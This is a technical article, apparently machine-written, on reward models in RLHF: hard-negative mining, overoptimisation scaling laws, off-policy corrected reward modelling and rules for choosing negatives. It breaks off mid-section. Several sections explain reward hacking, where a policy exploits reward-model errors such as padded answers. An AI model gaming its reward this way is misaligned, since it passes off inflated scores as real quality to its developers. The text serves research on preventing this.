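# Hard-negative mining and online mining loops for training reward models on policy outputs

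## What are reward models, hard negatives and mining loops?

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a score, which estimates how a person or a reliable checker would judge the response. Developers use reward models to train language models. The language model being trained, called the policy, writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely. Because the scores are estimates, some bad responses score as high as good ones, or nearly so. These are called hard negatives, and training on the score makes them more likely too. Hard-negative mining means searching for these responses and then retraining the reward model to score them lower. A mining loop repeats the search and the retraining as the policy changes.

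### From preference pairs to a trained policy

The usual procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) used it to train models that summarise Reddit posts, and *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) used it to make InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 that follows written instructions. Both teams started with a language model fine-tuned on human-written examples, collected preference pairs, fitted a reward model to them, and trained the policy on the reward model's score.

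A preference pair consists of two responses to one prompt, with the better one labeled "chosen" and the other "rejected". These labels are relative, and Lambert points out in *Preference Data*, a chapter of an online textbook on RLHF, that both responses in a pair may be wrong. For InstructGPT, about 40 contractors ranked four to nine responses at a time, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs.

To build the reward model, developers take a language model and replace its final layer with one that outputs a single number. They then fit it with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, which turns two scores into a probability:

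$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_c) - r_\theta(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_c$ the chosen response, $y_r$ the rejected one, and $r_\theta(x,y)$ the score that a reward model with parameters $\theta$ gives to response $y$. The left-hand side is the probability that a judge prefers $y_c$ to $y_r$. The difference between the two scores is the margin, and $\sigma$, the sigmoid function, squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1. A margin of 0 gives a probability of one half and a margin of 3 gives about 95%. Fitting means choosing $\theta$ to make the judges' actual labels as probable as possible, which is the same as minimising the average over all pairs of

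$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_c) - r_\theta(x,y_r)\big)$$

A pair with a margin of 3 adds a loss of 0.05, a pair with equal scores adds 0.69, and a pair that the reward model ranks in the wrong order by 2 points adds 2.13. Pairs with small or negative margins therefore provide most of the training signal, which is the basic case for hard negatives.

In *Reward Modeling*, Lambert derives this loss step by step and notes that only score differences matter. Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so adding a constant to every score for that prompt doesn't change the loss. A score of 4 on one prompt therefore need not indicate a better response than a 3 on another, and a search for suspiciously high scores should compare responses to the same prompt.

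The InstructGPT reward models predicted the preferences of the labellers they were trained on with 72.4% accuracy, and those of held-out labellers with 69.6%. The training labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, so these accuracies are respectable. But they are averages over the kind of response in the dataset, and policy training selects for responses with unusually high scores.

That training maximises the following objective:

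$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\, r_\theta(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} \,\right]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average over prompts $x$ from a dataset $D$ and responses $y$ sampled from the policy $\pi$. The term $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the policy produces $y$ in answer to $x$, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a reference policy, usually the fine-tuned model from which training started. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. If the policy is 20 times as likely as the reference to give some response, the logarithm of that ratio is about 3, and with $\beta = 0.1$ the penalty lowers the response's score by 0.3. The average of this logarithm over the policy's responses is the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from the reference, in units called nats.

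Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It discourages the policy from collapsing onto a single style of answer, and it keeps the policy's outputs close to those the reward model saw in training. Some researchers, including Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, express the same trade-off as a constraint and maximise the expected score subject to a KL divergence of at most $K$. Both approaches keep the policy near the reward model's training data, whereas mining extends that data to cover the outputs the policy now produces.

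Reward model training has involved repeated rounds of data collection from early on. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes an online version that keeps collecting samples and periodically retrains the reward model. Stiennon and colleagues also present their steps as a cycle, although in practice they changed their methods as labels accumulated. Ouyang and colleagues write that collection and training "can be iterated continuously", but most of their comparisons came from supervised policies and only some from policies trained on the reward. Mining adds a rule to this cycle for choosing which samples to label.

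### Kinds of reward model

A scalar reward model, like the one above, outputs only a number. A generative reward model first writes text, such as a critique or a rationale, and then gives its judgement. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) lists models of both kinds, including some that grade a single response and others that compare two. A written rationale gives a developer something to inspect when a judgement is wrong. It can also mislead, because accurate verdicts do not guarantee faithful reasoning, according to work that *RightDiff* (2026) reviews.

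Reward models also differ in their inputs. A reference-free model takes the prompt and the response, while a reference-based model also takes a correct answer and checks the response against it, which suits mathematics and other subjects with known solutions. The checker can be a set of rules or another model, so the categories overlap. For example, *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) gives the reference answer to a language model as a judge, and *Cooper* (2025) feeds the problem, reference and response to a reward model called VerifyRM.

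Checkers make mistakes even when they have the correct answer. In *VerifyBench*, Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested checkers on 2,000 responses that people had marked correct or incorrect. A widely used rule-based checker got 67% right, and the best language-model judge got 96%. On another 1,000 responses, drawn from cases where strong models disagreed, the best checkers got 88% right. A mining loop tends to collect contested responses like these.

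The other main difference between reward models is what they score. Outcome scoring looks at the final answer, and in the simplest case gives 1 if a checker accepts it and 0 otherwise. Process scoring, also known as step-by-step scoring, rates each intermediate step and adds up the scores. It penalizes a solution in which two errors cancel out, which outcome scoring would give full marks. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that step labels are harder to collect. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) adds that step scores are noisier, and that a policy can raise its reward with wordy steps that contribute nothing to the solution. Such padding is a natural source of hard negatives for a process reward model.

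Some papers call a model trained on pairs of one correct and one incorrect solution an outcome reward model, but Lambert classes it as an ordinary Bradley-Terry model because its loss is still pairwise.

### The gold-reward simulation

To find out whether training on a score has improved a policy, researchers need a second judgement that was not used in the training. Human judgement is the obvious choice, but the effects are often small and a careful study needs many measurements, so labelling quickly becomes expensive. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) instead used a large reward model in place of human labellers and defined its scores as the true, or gold, reward.

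"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" used the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT as the gold standard. This gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of policy responses, always marking the one with the higher gold score as chosen. The paper trained smaller reward models, called proxies, on these labels, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. It then optimised against a proxy using either reinforcement learning or best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The KL divergence of best-of-$n$ sampling from the initial policy is exactly $\log n - (n-1)/n$, or about 5.9 nats when $n$ is 1,000. Running the gold model gave the gold score at any point, and this score rose and later fell as the optimisation went on.

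Aouad and colleagues have since enlarged the simulation. Their gold model has 70 billion parameters, and their proxy models have 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They sampled 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts and formed up to 300,000 pairs.

The design is convenient, but it makes the labels more consistent than human ones. Gao and colleagues' gold model produces labels that never conflict, whereas InstructGPT's labellers disagreed with one another more than a quarter of the time. Aouad and colleagues address this in some runs by drawing each label at random according to the Bradley-Terry probability, so that pairs with similar scores sometimes get the "wrong" label. A harder problem is that the gold model is also a reward model and makes mistakes. If both the gold and proxy models give a response an undeserved high score, it counts as a success. This seems more likely when the two models are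 closely related, as in the 2022 experiments, where both descend from GPT-3, than when they come from different families, as in the 2026 experiments.

Gold labels also cost almost nothing, which matters for mining because labels account for much of the expense of each round. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), which retrains the reward model between stretches of policy training, uses a gold model for most of its experiments. It repeats one comparison with feedback from the language model GPT-4.1 nano, which is a useful check but still not human feedback.

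### Hard negatives before reward models

Mining comes from computer vision. A face detector has to tell faces from everything else, and a single photograph may contain tens of thousands of regions with no face in them. Most are easy to classify, so the detector learns nothing from them. The remedy is to train the detector on all the faces and a few random background regions, run it on more images, add its false alarms to the training set, and train it again. *Training Region-based Object Detectors with Online Hard Example Mining* (Shrivastava, Gupta and Girshick, 2016) traces this method to *Example-based Learning for View-based Human Face Detection* (Sung and Poggio, 1994). *Human Face Detection in Visual Scenes* (Rowley, Baluja and Kanade) used the same method, which avoided the need to choose by hand a set of non-faces that covered every possibility.

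Later researchers proved that a form of this alternation reaches the best solution for the whole dataset when training support vector machines, a simple kind of classifier. Neural networks have no such guarantee, and freezing a large network while searching for examples wastes time, so Shrivastava and colleagues shortened the cycle to a single training step. The network scores every candidate region in a couple of images, and the update uses only the 128 regions with the highest loss. This raised one network's detection accuracy by 2.4 points over the existing rule of thumb.

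In *FaceNet*, Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin (2015) trained a face-recognition network to place photographs of the same person close together and photographs of different people far apart. They warned that the hardest negatives across a whole dataset would largely be mislabelled or badly taken pictures, and that training on the very hardest early on could make the network map every face to the same point. They instead used "semi-hard" negatives, which are only slightly further from a given photograph than a matching one is.

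*Approximate Nearest Neighbor Negative Contrastive Learning for Dense Text Retrieval* (Xiong et al., 2020) trained a text retriever on negatives from the top of its own results, using an index of the entire corpus that was rebuilt every 10,000 training batches. On a standard passage-search test, which averages one over the rank of the first relevant passage, the retriever scored 0.330, compared with 0.261 with random negatives and 0.299 with negatives from keyword search. The method treats any highly ranked document without a "relevant" label as a negative, so relevant documents that nobody labeled become false negatives.

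The closest precursor to the reward-model version was developed for a chatbot. *Avoiding Echo-Responses in a Retrieval-Based Conversation System* (Fedorenko, Smetanin and Rodichev, 2018) studies a model that scores candidate replies to a message and returns the best, but which tended to repeat the message back. The paper describes training a series of models. The first, $M_0$, is trained on random wrong replies. Wrong replies that $M_0$ scores above the right one, or within a fixed distance below it, are then used to train $M_1$, which is used to find negatives for $M_2$, and so on. The paper's experiments used a simpler method, in which the current model picked negatives from each training batch. They excluded any that scored higher than the right reply, for much the same reason as Schroff and colleagues.

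Mining negatives only from replies did not reduce the echo and, if anything, made it worse. On average, the original message ranked even closer to the top than with random negatives. It dropped to around 20th place only when the messages themselves were used as negatives. That version raised average precision from 0.12 to 0.17, but filtering out exact copies gave 0.16. A mining procedure can correct only errors that appear in its candidate pool, and sometimes a simple rule provides most of the benefit.

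### When the negatives come from a policy

In all these cases the pool was fixed and finite, whereas a policy can write far more responses than anyone could index. But much of the search happens through the policy's training, which raises the probability of whatever scores well. Its samples therefore drift towards high scores, including undeserved ones, and ordinary sampling turns up hard negatives that a random collection of text would hardly ever contain. *ReNCE* (2026) uses the same drift. It trains a policy on the contrast between its own better and worse attempts, and during training the worse attempts improve and become harder to tell from the better ones.

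The pool also changes in response to the correction. Once the reward model gives one kind of bad response a lower score, further training pushes the policy towards whatever now scores highest, which may be a different kind of bad response. The convergence proof for support vector machines assumes a fixed dataset, so it doesn't cover this case. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) explains that the reward model has to extrapolate because the policy keeps moving away from the responses the reward model was trained on.

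Finally, hard negatives mined from policy outputs need new labels. In face detection, if annotators have already marked every face in a photograph, a detection anywhere else is a false alarm. A fresh response from a policy has no such annotation, and a high score doesn't show that the response is a hard negative, because an excellent response would also score high. People, a rule-based checker or a stronger model must judge whether the response is good, and if they wrongly label a good response as bad, the reward model learns to score good work lower.

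One turn of a generic mining loop goes like this:

1. Sample several responses to each prompt from the current policy.
2. Score them with the current reward model.
3. Select the responses most likely to be hard negatives, for instance those that score as high as a known good answer to the same prompt.
4. Send the selection to the label source, and keep as hard negatives only the responses it judges bad.
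5. Pair each hard negative with a better response to the same prompt, and add the pairs to the earlier preference data.
6. Retrain the reward model on the enlarged dataset.
7. Train the policy further on the new scores, with the KL penalty in place, and return to the first step.

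## Why does a fixed reward model fail as the policy changes?

A fixed reward model can fail for two reasons. As the policy changes, it may write responses unlike any in the preference data, so the reward model has to extrapolate. Training the policy on the reward model's scores also favours responses that the reward model overrates, including ones similar to the preference data. The two problems usually occur together, but new data may remove the need to extrapolate and still leave other errors for the policy to exploit.

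### When longer stops being better

Suppose a reward model was trained on answers of 50 to 200 tokens, where a token is a word or part of one, and learned that longer answers are better. That was true in this range because the longer answers explained more. Now suppose the policy writes answers of 800 tokens.

In an invented example, the true quality of an answer is $6h - h^2$, where $h$ is its length in hundreds of tokens. Quality peaks at 300 tokens, then declines as padding increases. The reward model can fit only a straight line. For answers spread evenly between 50 and 200 tokens, the least-squares line is $1.375 + 3.5h$. Its error in that range never exceeds 0.4, so a test on held-out answers of the same kind would reveal no problem. At 800 tokens, however, the line gives a score of 29.4, while the true quality is −16.

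A fixed reward model fails because of distribution shift. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) distinguishes two distributions of prompts and responses. The reward model is trained on the first, which combines the prompts chosen for labelling with responses from the reference policy. During policy training, it has to score the second, which contains the current policy's responses and possibly different prompts. A small average error on the first distribution doesn't guarantee a small average error on the second.

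Selection can favor overrated responses even when none has a length new to the reward model. An answer with 80 tokens of content and 110 tokens of repetition gets the same score as a good 190-token answer. Such padded answers may be rare, but they are more common among long answers, and anyone who draws 100 answers and keeps the highest-scoring one will keep a long one.

Gao and colleagues analyse a simple version of this, in which the score $\hat{X}$ is the true quality $X$ plus independent noise $Z$. If both follow normal distributions with mean zero, then

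$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid \hat{X} = \hat{x}] = \hat{x}\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

When the noise varies as much as the quality does, a response that scores 4 points above average is only 2 points better on average. Quality still rises with the score, so this kind of noise can't explain why quality eventually falls. Either the noise has a different shape or there is another cause. Gao and colleagues expect that distribution shift is mainly responsible, but this is their interpretation of the results, since they did not vary the two causes separately.

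Selection can also cause the shift. A policy whose answers initially run up to 200 tokens gets the highest reward for its longest ones, so it writes more of them. Some of its later samples reach 250 tokens and score even higher. Gao and colleagues mention that in other experiments, optimised policies wrote very long answers where short ones would have been preferable.

### Which errors do harm

Most reinforcement learning methods for language models compare a response's score with the average score of the policy's responses to the same prompt. The difference is called the advantage. Training makes the response more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) assumes that reward hacking often comes from advantages with the wrong sign.

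One overrated response can flip the sign of several responses' advantages, which are their scores minus the average. If four responses deserve scores of 1, 2, 2 and 1 but the reward model gives the last one a 5, the average rises from 1.5 to 2.5. The update then reinforces the last response, which it should have suppressed, and suppresses the two best. To address this, Ono and colleagues give less influence to responses whose advantage would change sign after a small change in the reward model's final layer.

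Other errors matter much less. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) analyses which responses gain probability during training. In the simplest case, the pull towards a response is its probability times its advantage, so a wrong score usually does little harm if it stays below the policy's initial average score. An error can even help, because a wrongly low score for a mediocre but common response may stop the policy from settling on it and missing a better one.

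Errors on very improbable responses are also harmless for a while. If the reward model is wrong only about a set of responses $\mathcal{Z}$, by at most $\Delta$, Shang and colleagues prove that training stays within a distance $\epsilon$ of training on the true reward up to time $T$, provided that

$$\pi_0(\mathcal{Z}) \le \frac{2\epsilon}{\Delta\, e^{10B^2T}}$$

where $\pi_0$ is the initial policy and $B$ bounds the size of the features that represent responses. The permitted probability shrinks exponentially with training time. An 800-token answer that the initial policy almost never writes may therefore be safe to overrate in a short run, but the theorem offers no such assurance for a long one. The proof covers a simplified policy with one prompt and exact gradients, so it is a guide to the mechanism and can't supply a safe training length for a real model.

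Correcting a reward model's known errors leaves its other errors in place. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes a reward model retrained with the exploits from an earlier run. The retrained model had about the same average test accuracy as the original. When the policy trained against it, results on a separate evaluation, MindEval, again rose and then fell while the reward model's score kept rising. The exploits in the new run were mostly different from the earlier ones.

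A fixed reward doesn't have to fail, at least in a short run. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model against a fixed judge for 100 steps and checked all 25,600 samples against an answer key. The average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy throughout. But the policy was probably under little pressure to find the judge's mistakes, because in 57% of the groups its eight answers were all right or all wrong, and those groups gave almost no usable training signal.

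### The overoptimisation curves

The classic measurements come from Gao and colleagues' gold-reward simulation of 2022. They set the initial policy's gold score to zero and plotted later scores against $d$, the square root of the KL divergence from that policy. Two formulas fitted the results, one for best-of-$n$ sampling and one for reinforcement learning:

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

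The coefficient $a$ determines the early gains, and $b$ determines how quickly they erode. With illustrative round values of $a = 1$ and $b = 0.1$, the best-of-$n$ formula gives 1.6 at $d = 2$, peaks at 2.5 at $d = 5$, and returns to zero at $d = 10$. By then the policy is no better than when it started, although its proxy score may still be rising. A $d$ of 5 means 25 nats, which would take about 200 billion samples per prompt, whereas the experiments went up to 60,000, or about 10 nats.

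The reinforcement learning formula peaks where $\log d = a/b - 1$. With $a = 1$ and $b = 0.5$, the peak is at $d = 2.7$, and the gain falls to zero at $d = 7.4$. The coefficients and distances are not comparable between the two methods, because reinforcement learning moves much further in KL divergence for the same improvement. The reinforcement learning formula also has an infinite slope at zero, so it can't be right for very small changes.

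Gao and colleagues chose both forms by trial and error. They settled on the best-of-$n$ form using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it predicted the results well when they later extended the experiment to $n = 60{,}000$. Larger reward models had smaller values of $b$. Policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their best gold scores at almost the same KL divergence, despite the difference in size.

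In these experiments, a stronger KL penalty stopped the policy earlier on the same curve but did not raise the gold score at any given distance. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, say the penalty keeps the policy from exploiting a flawed reward model. Gao and colleagues' result suggests it does this mainly by limiting how far training goes, though they warn the finding may depend on their settings.

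The same overoptimisation curve appears in direct alignment algorithms, which train the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula fits their win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence. Smaller models relied more heavily on length. A length correction changed the trade-off between win rate and KL divergence but did not remove the overoptimisation.

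Gao and colleagues had no clean formula for the effect of more preference data. Aouad and colleagues supply one. In their model, with $M$ comparisons and a KL divergence of at most $K$, the average gain in gold reward cannot exceed

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the gold reward and $p$ is the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The logarithm appears because the best of $M$ normally distributed values lies only about $\sqrt{2\log M}$ standard deviations above the mean. Ten times as many comparisons therefore support only about 2.3 more nats of movement.

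In their experiments, the best achievable gold score did grow this slowly as $M$ rose from 600 to 300,000. For the smallest proxy, $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 57.1% for a straight line in $M$. Plain $\log M$ explained 99.0%, so the slow growth is better established than the exact formula. The theorem also assumes that pairs are chosen without knowledge of their rewards. Mining picks pairs by their scores, so the bound doesn't directly apply to it.

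Gao and colleagues' formula also predicts the effect of retraining. If $k$ successive reward models, each trained on fresh human labels, share the distance $d$ equally, the final gold score is $b\,d\log k$ higher than with a single reward model. In the example with $b = 0.5$, one reward model has lost all its gains at $d = 7.4$, while four in succession would gain 5.1. The calculation assumes that $a$ and $b$ stay the same each time and that the distances add up, and Gao and colleagues did not test the prediction.

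### Why more of the same data is not enough

Someone might hope to avoid retraining by collecting a very large preference dataset at the start. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama argue against this in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Let $\pi_1$ be the policy that wrote the training pairs and $\pi_i$ a later one, and let $L_\pi(\theta)$ be the average pairwise loss on pairs sampled from $\pi$. As the dataset grows, fitting the reward model leads to parameters $\theta^\circ$ that minimise $L_{\pi_1}$. Training the later policy calls for the parameters $\theta^*$ that minimise $L_{\pi_i}$. By definition,

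$$L_{\pi_i}(\theta^\circ) \ge L_{\pi_i}(\theta^*)$$

The gap matters when the reward model is misspecified, meaning that no choice of parameters reproduces the judge's preferences exactly. The best-fitting parameters then depend on which responses are used to measure the fit. More pairs from $\pi_1$ give a more precise estimate of $\theta^\circ$, but they don't move $\theta^\circ$ towards $\theta^*$. As an estimate of $\theta^*$, the result is therefore inconsistent, which means it misses its target even with unlimited data. This version of the problem, where the inputs change and the judgements don't, is called covariate shift.

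The length example works the same way. The best-fitting line falls by 10 points per 100 tokens for answers of 700 to 900 tokens, but rises by 3.5 for answers of 50 to 200 tokens. Another million short answers would not change the second slope. A reward model that could represent the true curve would recover it from enough short answers. The argument therefore depends on misspecification, and it doesn't establish how large the gap is for a reward model with billions of parameters.

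### Correcting the reward model without new labels

The same paper proposes off-policy corrected reward modelling (OCRM), which reuses the original pairs and labels but changes how much each pair counts. An average over one distribution can always be rewritten as a weighted average over another:

$$L_{\pi_i}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_i}\big[\mathcal{L}(\theta)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_1}\big[w\,\mathcal{L}(\theta)\big]$$

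The weight $w$ is the probability of a labelled pair under the later policy divided by its probability under the first. Under either policy, that probability is the product of four terms: the probability of the prompt, the probabilities of the two responses, and the probability that the judge prefers $y_c$ to $y_r$. The prompts and the judge are the same in both cases, so their terms cancel:

$$w = \frac{\pi_i(y_c \mid x)\,\pi_i(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_1(y_c \mid x)\,\pi_1(y_r \mid x)}$$

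If the later policy is 20 times as likely as the earlier policy to write the chosen response and half as likely to write the rejected one, OCRM gives the pair a weight of 10. This reweighting avoids the expense of collecting new labels each round and the risk of retraining on model-generated pseudo-labels.

Recomputing the weights after every policy update would take too long, so OCRM works in stages. The policy trains on 100,000 of its own samples. The reward model then retrains on the original 278,496 pairs with new weights, and the current policy becomes the new reference for the KL penalty. In the main test, Pythia 1B, a small open language model, summarised Reddit posts, and a gold model compared its summaries with reference summaries. Averaged over three runs, the win rate was 62.9% with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, 71.4% with two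 stages of OCRM, and 73.6% with three. For a chatbot based on Qwen 2.5 1.5B, the improvement was smaller, from 66.1% to 69.5%. When GPT-4.1 nano supplied the labels and judged the summaries, the win rate rose from 57.0% to 70.4%. OCRM added about a fifth to the training time.

### Where the gain comes from

These are good results, but OCRM changes several things at once. The paper separates some of them in a further experiment with Pythia 1B, with one run for each setting:

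| Method | Reward model retrained | KL reference moved | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | No | No | 59.6% |
| PPO with value function and optimiser reset | No | No | 60.0% |
| PPO with new KL reference | No | Yes | 67.5% |
| OCRM, two stages | Yes | Yes | 68.6% |
| OCRM, three stages | Yes | Yes | 71.7% |

With two stages, OCRM gains 9 points over PPO, and moving the KL reference accounts for 7.9 of them. The remaining 1.1 points are well within the variation between runs, which had a standard deviation of 2.7 points for PPO in the main test. With three stages, OCRM leads the KL-only run by 4.2 points, but this is still weak evidence because each figure comes from a single run.

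A stronger reason for doubt is that OCRM's weights leave the reward model's training objective nearly unchanged. Raw weights vary enormously, so OCRM raises them to the power 0.001, which turns a weight of 10 billion into 1.02. It also mixes some of the later policy into the denominator, which caps the ratio at 10 before flattening. No pair can therefore have a weight above 1.0023, and a pair that has become $e^{50}$ times less likely still has a weight of 0.95.

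A sweep over exponents doesn't strengthen the evidence that the weights help. Without the mixing step, exponents of 0.001, 0.003, 0.01 and 0.03 gave win rates of 74.3%, 70.0%, 74.3% and 72.2%. All of them beat PPO's 64.4%, but the uneven pattern looks more like noise than the effect of stronger correction. The experiments also lack a run that retrains the reward model with equal weights. A second reward model trained on the same pairs may make somewhat different mistakes, and that alone could disrupt the policy's exploitation of the first.

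Later work by some of the same researchers also suggests that the KL reference matters. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, used the same summarisation task and gold model but never retrained the reward model. Periodically resetting the reference raised Pythia 1B from 62.2% to 78.1%. It also helped Pythia 2.8B and Qwen 2.5 0.5B, but Qwen 2.5 1.5B fell from 82.5% to 82.0%.

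In theory, resets are equivalent to weakening the KL penalty. The best policy under a penalty of strength $\beta$ is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}$, and repeating the step $i$ times gives $\pi_1 e^{ir/\beta}$, the same as a single run with penalty $\beta/i$. But when Ackermann and colleagues weakened the penalty directly, no setting matched the resets. They argue that long training between resets brings the policy to flatter maxima, where small changes to the policy hardly affect its score. In their runs, the reward model's loss on the policy's current samples fell as the policy settled, even though the reward model hadn't changed. A fixed reward model can evidently be more accurate for some policies than for others. Resets are not a dependable remedy, since on a chatbot task they did no better than an ordinary penalty for two of three model sizes.

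### What reweighting cannot do

*The sample size required in importance sampling* (Chatterjee and Diaconis, 2015) shows that, under conditions common in practice, estimating an average under one distribution from samples of another takes roughly $e^{D}$ samples, where $D$ is the KL divergence between them. Two independent responses have twice the divergence of one, so 278,496 pairs are enough for a policy that has moved about 6 nats per response. A policy that has moved 25 nats per response would need about $5 \times 10^{21}$ pairs. With fewer pairs than required, a few with huge weights tend to dominate the estimate. Flattening the weights prevents this, but the result no longer estimates the loss on the later policy's responses.

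OCRM did work with unflattened weights in a toy problem, where the policy chose points in a small square and the reward model had only four hidden units. Three stages brought the policy close to the optimum, while ordinary training stalled. But the first policy's samples were already spread across the square, so the data included points near those the policy chose later.

Language model data rarely have that coverage. A language model gives every possible response a probability above zero, so the ratio in the weight always exists, but a response that the first policy writes once in $e^{50}$ attempts will not be among a few hundred thousand pairs, and reweighting can't add it. In the length example, reweighting can at most put all the emphasis on answers close to 200 tokens. The fitted line then rises by 2 points per 100 tokens instead of 3.5, and an 800-token answer scores 20 instead of 29.4,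 when its true quality is −16. To make the slope negative, the data would need labelled answers of more than 300 tokens, and the first policy didn't write any.

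## Which policy outputs should be chosen as hard negatives?

Reweighting old pairs doesn't add any new responses, so a mining loop has to collect and label some. A policy can generate thousands of responses in the time a person takes to judge a few, but the reward model would learn very little from most of them. The usual advice is to label the bad responses that the reward model scores highest. The loss function and most comparisons at equal cost support this up to a point, but the reward model can learn the wrong thing from some hard negatives.

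### How strongly a pair pulls on the reward model

For a pair with margin $m$, the Bradley-Terry loss $-\log\sigma(m)$ has the derivative

$$\frac{d\mathcal{L}}{dm} = -\sigma(-m)$$

The minus sign means that raising the margin lowers the loss. The size of the derivative, $\sigma(-m)$, is the pair's gradient weight and equals the probability that the reward model currently assigns to the wrong order. A pair with a margin of 3 has a weight of 0.05, a tie has 0.5, and a pair misranked by 2 points has 0.88. That misranked pair therefore has about as much weight as 19 pairs with a margin of 3. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) derives the same expression for scores of single reasoning steps and builds a training method, PRISM, on it.

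The weight is only half of the gradient. By the chain rule,

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = -\sigma(-m)\,\big[\nabla_\theta r_\theta(x,y_c) - \nabla_\theta r_\theta(x,y_r)\big]$$

and the bracket depends on how the two responses differ. If they are nearly identical, the bracket is small, and a tie between them moves the parameters less than a weight of 0.5 suggests.

The bracket also sets the direction of the update. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, work this out for a reward model that is a linear function of fixed features, $r = w \cdot h$. With a squared penalty of strength $\lambda$ on the weights, and leaving out a scaling constant, the best weights satisfy

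$$w^* = \frac{1}{\lambda}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\sigma(-w^*\!\cdot d)\,d\,\big], \qquad d = h_c - h_r$$

where $h_c$ and $h_r$ are the features of the chosen and rejected responses. The result is an average of the differences between good and bad responses, in which badly ranked pairs count most. Any feature that both responses share cancels out of $d$. A rejected response that is longer than the chosen one teaches the reward model something about length, whether or not length was the problem.

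### Six rollouts and six rules

Suppose a policy answers one mathematics problem six times. The reward model scores the answers 2.1, 1.8, 1.5, 0.4, −0.3 and −1.6, and a checker finds that those scoring 2.1, 0.4 and −1.6 are wrong. The average score is 0.65, so policy training would reinforce the wrong answer scoring 2.1 the most and suppress the right answer scoring −0.3.

Three right and three wrong answers make nine possible pairs. For selection rules that pick only the rejected response, the table pairs it with the right answer at 1.8.

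| Rule | Chosen | Rejected | Margin | Gradient weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random wrong response | 1.8 | 2.1, 0.4 or −1.6 | −0.3, 1.4 or 3.4 | 0.57, 0.20 or 0.03 |
| Highest-scored wrong response | 1.8 | 2.1 | −0.3 | 0.57 |
| Smallest margin | −0.3 | 2.1 | −2.4 | 0.92 |
| Smallest positive margin | 1.5 | 0.4 | 1.1 | 0.25 |
| Largest ensemble disagreement | −0.3 | −1.6 | 1.3 | 0.21 |
| Minimal edit of a good response | 1.8 | edited copy, 1.7 | 0.1 | 0.48 |

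Picking a wrong response at random selects the overrated answer one time in three and gives an average weight of 0.27. Picking the highest-scored wrong response selects the overrated answer every time and doubles the average weight.

The smallest-margin rule pairs the most overrated wrong answer with the most underrated right one, so a single update corrects both. It is also the rule most vulnerable to labelling mistakes, because a good response that the checker wrongly rejects will often look like a badly misranked pair. If "smallest" means closest to zero, the rule instead pairs the answer scored 1.8 with the one scored 2.1. Requiring a positive margin is the reward-model counterpart of FaceNet's semi-hard negatives and is safer in the same way, but in this example it excludes every pair that contains the answer scored 2.1.

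The six scores alone don't determine the ensemble's choice. The table assumes that two more reward models, trained slightly differently, give margins of −1.5 and 3.0 to the pair scored −0.3 and −1.6, and that all three models roughly agree on the other pairs. Disagreement between models helps distinguish two possible causes of a small margin. The responses may be about equally good, in which case another label adds little and all the models should give small margins. Or the reward model may not have learned which response is better, in which case the margins tend to vary across models.

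The last rule creates a negative instead of selecting one from the rollouts. In this invented example, someone changes a number in the correct answer, which scored 1.8, and the reward model lowers the score by only 0.1.

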